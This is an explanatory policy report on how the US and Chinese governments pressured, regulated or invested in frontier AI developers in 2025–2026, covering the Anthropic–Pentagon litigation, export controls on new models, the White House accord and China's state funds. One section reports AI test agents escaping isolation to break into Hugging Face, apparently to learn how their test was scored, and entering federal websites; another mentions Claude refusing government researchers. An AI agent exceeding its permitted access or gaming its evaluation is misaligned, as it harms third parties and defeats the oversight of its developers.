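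Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use while the second implied that the government needed it.

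Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. The ban on contractors was far more serious than losing the Pentagon's own contracts, because Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic, sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

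Hegseth never used the DPA. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government's entire written case was a four-page memo, which Michael finished three days after Hegseth had announced the decision.

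Lin concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that no law let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic also argued, relying on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products, but Lin held that it had not shown this. *Youngstown* evidently gives a company less protection when the government stops using its products than when the government seizes its property.

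The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, because the way Anthropic trained Claude might limit what the department could do with it.

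The judges cited as evidence an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was weak support for a military ban, because the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

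The two rulings interpret different laws, so both can stand, but they contradict each other about the government's motive. Lin found that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin's account explains more of the evidence, including Michael's friendly email and Hegseth's announcement of the punishment before anyone had written down the reasons.

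Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and on 18 November the government asked the court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic.

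### Pressure without ownership

The government put this pressure on Anthropic without owning shares in it, passing a law or paying compensation. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

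Anthropic could survive a loss of $5 billion, which would be about 6 percent of the annualized revenue it reached in October. But Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage, so the company's growth in 2026 is poor evidence that such sanctions are harmless. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in before a judge could block the sanctions.

People disagree about whether the government should have this much influence. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the department needs certainty from a supplier whose AI it relies on in operations. The former officials fear that developers will stop setting safety limits if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any limit it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling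 Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Thayer's argument supports switching suppliers, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with, but it is a much weaker defence of Hegseth's order to every military contractor.

Despite this pressure, Anthropic did not accept the clause. The two restrictions existed only in the written agreement. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter the model or switch it off once the department had it. The department could have broken the agreement without Anthropic's knowledge, but it wanted the company's consent.

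The government also wanted Anthropic's future models, which no designation could provide. In April, with the dispute in court, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with advanced hacking skills. News reports soon said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government got access because Anthropic offered it. If the company had kept Mythos to itself, officials could have tried a priority order under the DPA, and a court would have had to decide whether the Act covers a model that its developer has never put on sale.

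## How far Washington moved toward control in 2025 and 2026

The years 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of the prediction that a revolutionary technology leads the state to get involved. AI became much more capable, its makers began to warn about it in public, and some of their systems broke into other organisations' computers. If importance and alarm are enough, the US government should have taken substantial control by December 2026. It took some, mainly through shares in companies that do not develop frontier models, and for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 it influenced who could use the newest frontier models.

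### Shares in steel and chips

The second Trump administration began with U.S. Steel, obtaining a golden share in the company in 2025 in exchange for approving its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The government can use the share to veto plant closures and certain other decisions.

Intel came next. In August 2025 Trump called on the chip maker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about a tenth of the company. Trump said he had suggested this to Tan and Tan had agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

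The administration paid for its Intel shares with grants that the company had been awarded but had not yet fully received. Some of the grants came under a 2022 law meant to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Yeni Safak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* explains that the administration converted $8.9 billion of the grants into 433.3 million shares, or about $20.50 a share. By April 2026 the shares were worth $36 billion, four times as much, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

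This made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it almost no formal control. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government's single golden share in U.S. Steel gives it more formal power. But Intel's chief executive will probably listen to the president anyway, because Trump had just demanded his resignation. One Intel shareholder complained that Trump had taken a tenth of the company "by threatening the CEO", according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*.

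### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which sounded much more like a state AI project. In the order, he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, to link the labs' supercomputers, scientific data and instruments into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific AI models and build AI agents that can plan and run experiments. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

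Comparing the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project is misleading. The mission aimed to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and materials, and the order creating it did not direct anyone to build AGI. The order also provided no money, so the work depended on what Congress chose to fund. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI, because they had the models and chips it needed. Groves had also relied on companies, but he decided what they built, whereas the Genesis Mission gave the department no say over the models these companies developed for everyone else.

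### Voluntary tests and a compulsory licence

By the spring of 2026, officials were worried about models that could find and exploit software faults, especially Anthropic's Mythos. They drafted an order asking developers to give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had called him to argue that a 90-day review would slow American companies in their race with China.

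He signed a milder version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that it cut the review to 30 days, although some in the industry had wanted 14. Participation was voluntary. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order also expressly disclaimed any authority to require developers to get a licence or permission.

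Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. In a letter that arrived on the evening of 12 June, the department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that complying required it to disable both models for every customer, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

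*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, explains that the department had used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The export rules let the government require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so an online product with customers and staff from many countries is very exposed to these rules. Officials were able to take two of the world's best models off the market without needing the Defense Production Act, a court order or a new law.

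The government soon eased the controls. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. In return, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing both models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on both models lasted 18 days. The department lifted them on 30 June, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

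By then, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to customers the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That report relied on an unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in a statement quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026): "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials commented on them. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal way to release a model.

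After more government tests, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", but a White House official denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

This was probably right as a statement of law, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Unlike a company challenging a formal refusal, OpenAI had no published criteria to read and no decision to appeal.

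These weeks are the best evidence for soft nationalization so far, because Anthropic could not decline the order. But the government gave up its new veto as soon as it was satisfied with the safeguards, and a government determined to take control would probably have kept it. Even the temporary limits divided Trump's supporters. Sacks warned that the country departed from its strategy of encouraging innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

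### The talk of shares in AI developers

Trump first spoke publicly about shares in AI developers on 5 June. He told reporters on Air Force One that his team would look into giving Americans a stake in the companies, an arrangement he called "a partnership with the American public". Bernie Sanders had just announced his plan to take half of the companies' stock. When reporters asked about the similarity, Trump said that his voters' and Sanders's voters' economic views "aren't that far apart". According to Fortune, Palantir's Alex Karp warned that week that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the developers.

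The idea of a small stake had come from the industry. OpenAI had raised it with the White House more than a year earlier, and in July the *Financial Times* reported that its executives had suggested 5 percent. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values this stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation in March. The government might then have sought the same share of other developers. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

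A company might offer 5 percent because it fears losing half. It would also gain government support, since, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out, the government would profit from helping the company grow. A 2 percent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. As with Sanders's fund, this financial interest would make it harder to delay a launch. The public could end up with less control than it had in June 2026, when officials switched off Anthropic's best models without owning any shares in the company.

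The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that foreign customers would distrust a developer partly owned by Washington, as many Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. It was also unclear whether the government could accept the shares without an act of Congress. By early December the government had not announced a stake in any frontier developer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the accord

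In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and believed it had isolated them, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Other incidents involved the government directly. OpenAI's agents reportedly got into federal websites. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk cites. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him. By then officials had had several clear warnings, which is what people who expect the state to take over AI often say officials are waiting for.

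Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes. On 28 September, the day after he had dinner with Amodei, he gave an interview to TIME. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that he said no when asked whether he would nationalize the leading AI developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." TGcom24's account of the interview, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, describes his refusal to nationalize as categorical.

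The next day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, prevent them from hacking, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor would also check the controls, and a committee of independent directors would make sure the company fixed any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

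The accord gives no official the right to inspect a company or stop a training run, and a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On the same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" wherever the law allows.

The government therefore responded more gently to attacks by AI agents than it had in June to the risk that foreigners might misuse a model. One likely reason is that officials could use existing export law in June, but no equivalent federal law let them order a company to keep better control of its own agents. They could have asked Congress for such a law but did not.

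### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who negotiated with Anthropic during its dispute with the department. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

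The Force must report to Trump within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of too much regulation. It can make recommendations, but nothing the administration has published lets it enforce the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* observes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

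Clayton has sounded stricter than the president. He said in October that Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The Force is considering whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Such a duty would be a real change from the accord, and Trump might not need a new law to impose it, since Biden based his reporting rules on the Defense Production Act.

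In December the administration and the companies agreed on dates for parts of the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor, but the companies still choose and pay the auditors.

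### The November elections and the bills in Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece very hostile to the party's plans for AI, cites projections of 54 Democratic senators, with two seats undecided, and more than 250 Democratic representatives. That is enough to pass many bills, but to override a Trump veto of an AI law, the Democrats would need the votes of about a dozen Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

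Two bills from the party's left would go furthest:

- Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade a large AI data centre, generally one above 20 megawatts, until Congress had passed a set of other laws. These would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and give local communities a veto over each site.
- Under the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, developers would have to stop training or modifying any system that had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had issued safety rules. Superintelligence itself would remain illegal permanently.

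Sanders sponsors both bills in the Senate. Neither version of the superintelligence bill had received a hearing by November.

Both bills would impose bans rather than public ownership. In 1946 Congress kept private companies out of bomb-making so that the government could make the bombs itself, but the sponsors of the superintelligence bill do not want the government to build superintelligence either. Under that bill, the state could acquire a developer's assets and intellectual property only through forfeiture, as punishment for breaking the ban. Among Sanders's proposals, only his tax paid in shares would make the public an owner.

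Most other proposals are much milder. They include federal safety standards, regular independent tests of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system, according to the Associated Press. Lawmakers have not agreed on which to pursue or whether federal law should override existing state rules.

Some of the most forceful limits have come from the states. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze environmental permits and grid connections for data centres in August while the state audited them. New York began a one-year pause on the largest new data centres in July. Abbott lost his seat in November to a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a wider freeze, and the winning candidates in Georgia and Ohio also supported pauses. Goldman Sachs estimates that, from January, states whose Democratic leaders favour starting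 or extending such pauses will have 45 percent of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

Goldman expects the pauses to be short, and local objections are often about electricity bills and noise rather than superintelligence. But a governor who refuses to connect a data centre to the grid can delay it for months, and no federal agency was using a comparable power over American data centres in 2026.

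### The Nvidia stake under discussion

Nvidia's dealings with Washington in 2025 showed how much influence a president can have over a company without owning any of it. In April, the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which halted sales. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licenses. In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

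The next day Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. On 1 December the news outlet Semafor reported that he was seriously considering one, though he had not raised it with the company.

An Nvidia stake would be much harder to arrange than the one in Intel. Nvidia has no comparable unpaid grants for the government to convert into shares. It also does not need money, which is why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in August 2025. Even at Nvidia's 2024 value, a tenth of the company would have cost about $300 billion, more than 30 times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Trump said he worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House says that outside institutions manage his investments.

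By then the government owned stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News. Most of the roughly $10 billion it had committed by February went to Intel. The other companies include GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, and several that mine or process critical minerals. In May the government took stakes in nine quantum computer developers. Earlier administrations mostly bought shares during wars or financial crises and with congressional approval, as in the 2008 bank rescues. Cato's Tad DeHaven says this administration has built its portfolio without such approval, and expects the Democrats to investigate it in 2027.

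The administration's forty-one stakes are a large departure from recent American practice, especially for a Republican president. They are weaker evidence that the state is taking over AI, because the administration has bought into the supply chain behind AI but not into any leading developer of frontier models.

### Why officials held back

Trump's main stated reason is competition with other countries. "We're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning," he told TIME (2026). He fears that China will build the data centres that the United States refuses to build. This explains why he dislikes rules that slow companies down, but Aschenbrenner and the commission that advised Congress cited the same rival as a reason for a government project. Officials worried about China will leave AI to private companies only if they also believe that these companies are the fastest way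 to stay ahead.

The second reason is money. Trump said that regulation could put AI companies out of business and that "we're making a lot of money with that industry" (Anews, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026). He also sees AI as a driver of the stock market. Growth and share prices depend so heavily on a few companies that any attempt to take them over could cause an immediate loss that voters would notice.

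Trump also thinks that companies can police themselves and that prosecutors can deal with any that misbehave. He called the Department of Justice his "guardrail". Relying on prosecutors would work badly for the incidents of 2026, because American computer-crime law generally requires someone to have broken in on purpose, and no person at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors also usually act only after the harm is done, which would be too late in a catastrophe.

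Lobbying clearly had some effect. The calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks in May came hours before Trump dropped an order he had been ready to sign, and the review period fell from 90 days to 30. But officials still suspended Anthropic's models in June and limited OpenAI's launch, although both companies objected to the process. By the autumn some AI executives were asking for federal regulation and Trump was still refusing it, so the companies' opposition to rules cannot explain that refusal.

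The industry also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group that favours regulation. It is hard to tell what effect this spending had. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order months before these donations, so the donations did not create his views, but they may have made him less willing to change them. The Democrats' victory is weak evidence that the spending was ineffective, since Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties.

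The public favoured more caution than Trump did. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, and TIME cited a poll in which 71 percent opposed building data centres. These figures help explain why candidates in both parties turned against data centres. They do not show that Americans want the government to own AI companies, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may well prefer Sanders's ban to his fund.

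Trump believes AI may matter more than the Industrial Revolution. He is holding back from taking control of it because he rejects the idea that leaving it in private hands is very dangerous.

### Which levers moved

| Lever | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in chip makers | None | About 10% of Intel and 2% of GlobalFoundries, with Nvidia under discussion |
| Shares in frontier developers | None | None, though Trump says he "might" |
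| Control over training | Companies had to report very large runs until Trump revoked the rule | No federal requirement |
| Control over release | None | Voluntary tests, plus export controls that suspended two models for 18 days |
| Safety rules | Companies had to share test results until Trump revoked the rule | Voluntary audits, with compulsory incident reports under study |
| Government purchasing | Ordinary contracts | Used to punish Anthropic, with courts divided over the legality |
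| State project | None | The Genesis Mission, for scientific research |

The federal government's influence has grown most where it needed no new law, through export rules, procurement rules, grants it had not yet paid out and phone calls from the president. Trump can adopt or drop such tools quickly, and companies never know in advance what they will require. The government has not used measures that would need Congress, such as licensing training or buying the developers. It has less formal control over training than it had when Biden left office.

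The stricter test counts only powers that a company cannot refuse. By that test, the soft nationalization forecast has one clear success, the export controls of June 2026. The law behind them is still in force, so the Commerce Department could use it again as soon as a developer releases its next model.

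## What China and other governments have chosen

American courts would make a seizure of OpenAI slow and very expensive, and Trump says he does not want one. China's leaders face neither obstacle. By 1956 the Chinese Communist Party had put nearly all private industry under state or collective ownership, and the state still owns the largest banks, the railways and the telephone companies. Chinese courts do not overrule the leadership. In July 2021 the government ordered companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects to become nonprofits, and the largest of them lost more than half of their market value within days. If American law or faith in markets explained why frontier AI is in private hands, we would expect the Chinese state to own China's developers.

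### Who owns the Chinese developers

The Chinese state does not own most of the country's leading AI developers. ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, is a private company with American investment funds among its shareholders. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trades on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, grew with venture capital funding. Zhipu began at Tsinghua University and has taken money from several city governments, but it also has private investors.

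DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company best known abroad, belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. For years it refused outside money and relied on funding from Liang's hedge fund, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. In June 2026 it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) describes the unusual terms. Commercial investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to invest through a partnership that Liang controls, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state-owned National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly and can vote them.

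These terms come from press reports, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Company records do show the fund as a direct shareholder, but with a small stake, which Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts at about 0.28 percent. CIW puts Liang's control at roughly 84 percent, so he can outvote the fund on everything unless it also has a veto.

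State investors supplied a larger share of DeepSeek's funding in October, when the company raised another 105.5 billion yuan. Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, relays a report that they provided 27 percent of this money, compared with 2 percent of the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* says only that the state's share of the round was more than a fifth, and values the company at 615.5 billion yuan. On these figures, state investors bought between 3.4 and 4.6 percent of DeepSeek, less than the 5 percent that OpenAI's executives reportedly suggested giving to Washington. Most of them got no voting rights, and some other state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure.

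The state fund's other holdings are similar. It has about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) and may invest only in AI. According to a count in Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), the fund owns 0.8 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and about 1.1 percent of Kling, a video generator, and it led a large funding round at Moonshot. The fund's known investments in its first 21 months totaled only about 5.4 billion yuan, though the true figure is probably higher because it does not publish a list.

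A Chinese founder who needs a large sum may have few alternatives to state money. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022. Wang writes in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, partly because of American restrictions. The state filled the gap by putting capital into many competing companies, as it had done earlier with solar panels and electric cars.

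### Control without ownership

The Chinese government has much power over companies in which it holds few shares or none. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech.

Some of this power comes through golden shares. The internet regulator and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017, and Sina counts at least 36 AI companies among the fund's 100 investments. In 2021 a company partly owned by the fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, although a stake that small would not normally come with a board seat.

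The Party is also present inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires employers to accommodate one. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these branches matter in an AI developer. A branch may do little more than organise study sessions, but it gives officials a channel into the company that the US government does not have at Anthropic.

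China's control most relevant to AI is registration. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering the public in China a service that could influence opinion. Under guidelines from 2024, developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on subjects from discrimination to subversion of the state, and at least 90 percent of a model's answers to a sample must be acceptable. An American version of these rules would be very hard to defend under the First Amendment.

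Registration lets the Chinese state veto a model's public release in China, a power the US government held over Anthropic for only 18 days. But the rules exempt research and a company's internal use, so a developer can train a model without permission. They also don't stop a developer from giving the finished model away, whereas Congress in 1946 would not have let DuPont give away plutonium. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their best models.

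The Chinese government also uses chips to steer AI development. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so it matters who gets them. In 2025 Chinese regulators pressed large technology companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips and more Chinese ones, although many developers preferred Nvidia's. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that China is building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres, and that local governments subsidise computing for developers. It also describes the allocation of chips to companies as inefficient. This is evidence against state direction, though the government may accept some waste in return for a domestic chip industry.

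### State laboratories and state companies

None of China's leading models in 2026 comes from a state laboratory. RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation at private companies and says state support makes them more competitive.

China's state-backed organisations have tried to build leading models themselves. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry support, announced a model called Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That comparison made Wu Dao look more impressive than it was, because it used only a fraction of its weights at a time, but the academy was then among the most ambitious AI laboratories in the world. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, was also a founder of Zhipu, and companies like Zhipu, rather than the academy, went on to build products people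 used. The Shanghai AI Laboratory still publishes respectable models, and China Telecom, a state company, has trained a very large one entirely on Chinese chips, but neither has caught up with DeepSeek or Alibaba.

China therefore offers some support for Tyler Cowen's view that governments are bad at advanced software. China's record is better evidence than America's because China has actually funded public laboratories to build large models. But no Chinese laboratory has had a budget like the Manhattan Project's, and a state that concentrated its chips and best researchers in one place might do better.

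### A tighter grip in 2026

The government took several steps in 2026, and most of them concerned people and foreign money.

- In April it reportedly began to require strategically important AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment, according to *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).
- By May, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people by their importance to the country, not just by their rank.
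- By September some of these people's spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).
- On 15 September new rules took effect that allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes.

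The travel reports rest on unnamed sources, and the ministry did not comment, so outsiders don't know how many people are affected. The case of Manus, an AI start-up, shows what officials fear. The company moved from China to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China while it investigated.

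Cheng's 2024 report on soft nationalization listed limits on researchers' travel among the measures Washington might one day adopt. Beijing adopted such limits first. It lets DeepSeek publish its weights but forbids the company's engineers to travel abroad without permission, even on holiday. This makes sense if the government values the ability to build the next model more than it values the last one. But the limits may lead ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to stop.

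*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism". The phrase fits China's system, in which several private companies compete while the state decides who may invest in them, where their staff may go and what content their products may provide to the Chinese public.

### American and Chinese money

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows a very large gap in private investment.

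| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Total, 2013–2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $757.3 billion | 1,953 |
| China | $12.4 billion | $131.8 billion | 161 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $34.1 billion | 172 |
| India | $4.1 billion | $15.4 billion | 108 |

American companies raised 23 times as much investment as Chinese companies in 2025. Investment grew by 160 percent in the United States that year and by 32 percent in China.

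The ratio exaggerates the difference in what the two countries spend on AI. It counts only money that companies raise from private investors, so it misses what Alibaba and ByteDance, like Google, pay for out of their own profits. It also leaves out the Chinese government's guidance funds, state investment funds meant to earn a return and serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which is more than all the private investment the survey found in China since 2013.

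The two Chinese totals add up to about $316 billion, well under half of the American private figure. This sum is rough because the periods differ and some deals may be counted twice. The American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which is roughly a ninth of the Chinese funds' estimated total.

The 2025 figures for China are already out of date. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, nearly twice what all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors in 2025. In a single week in November, Anthropic raised about five times as much as DeepSeek.

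Cost is a weaker explanation for American restraint than it first appears, because a state can gain influence for far less than $285.9 billion. The Chinese fund got the only outside vote at DeepSeek in June for about $140 million.

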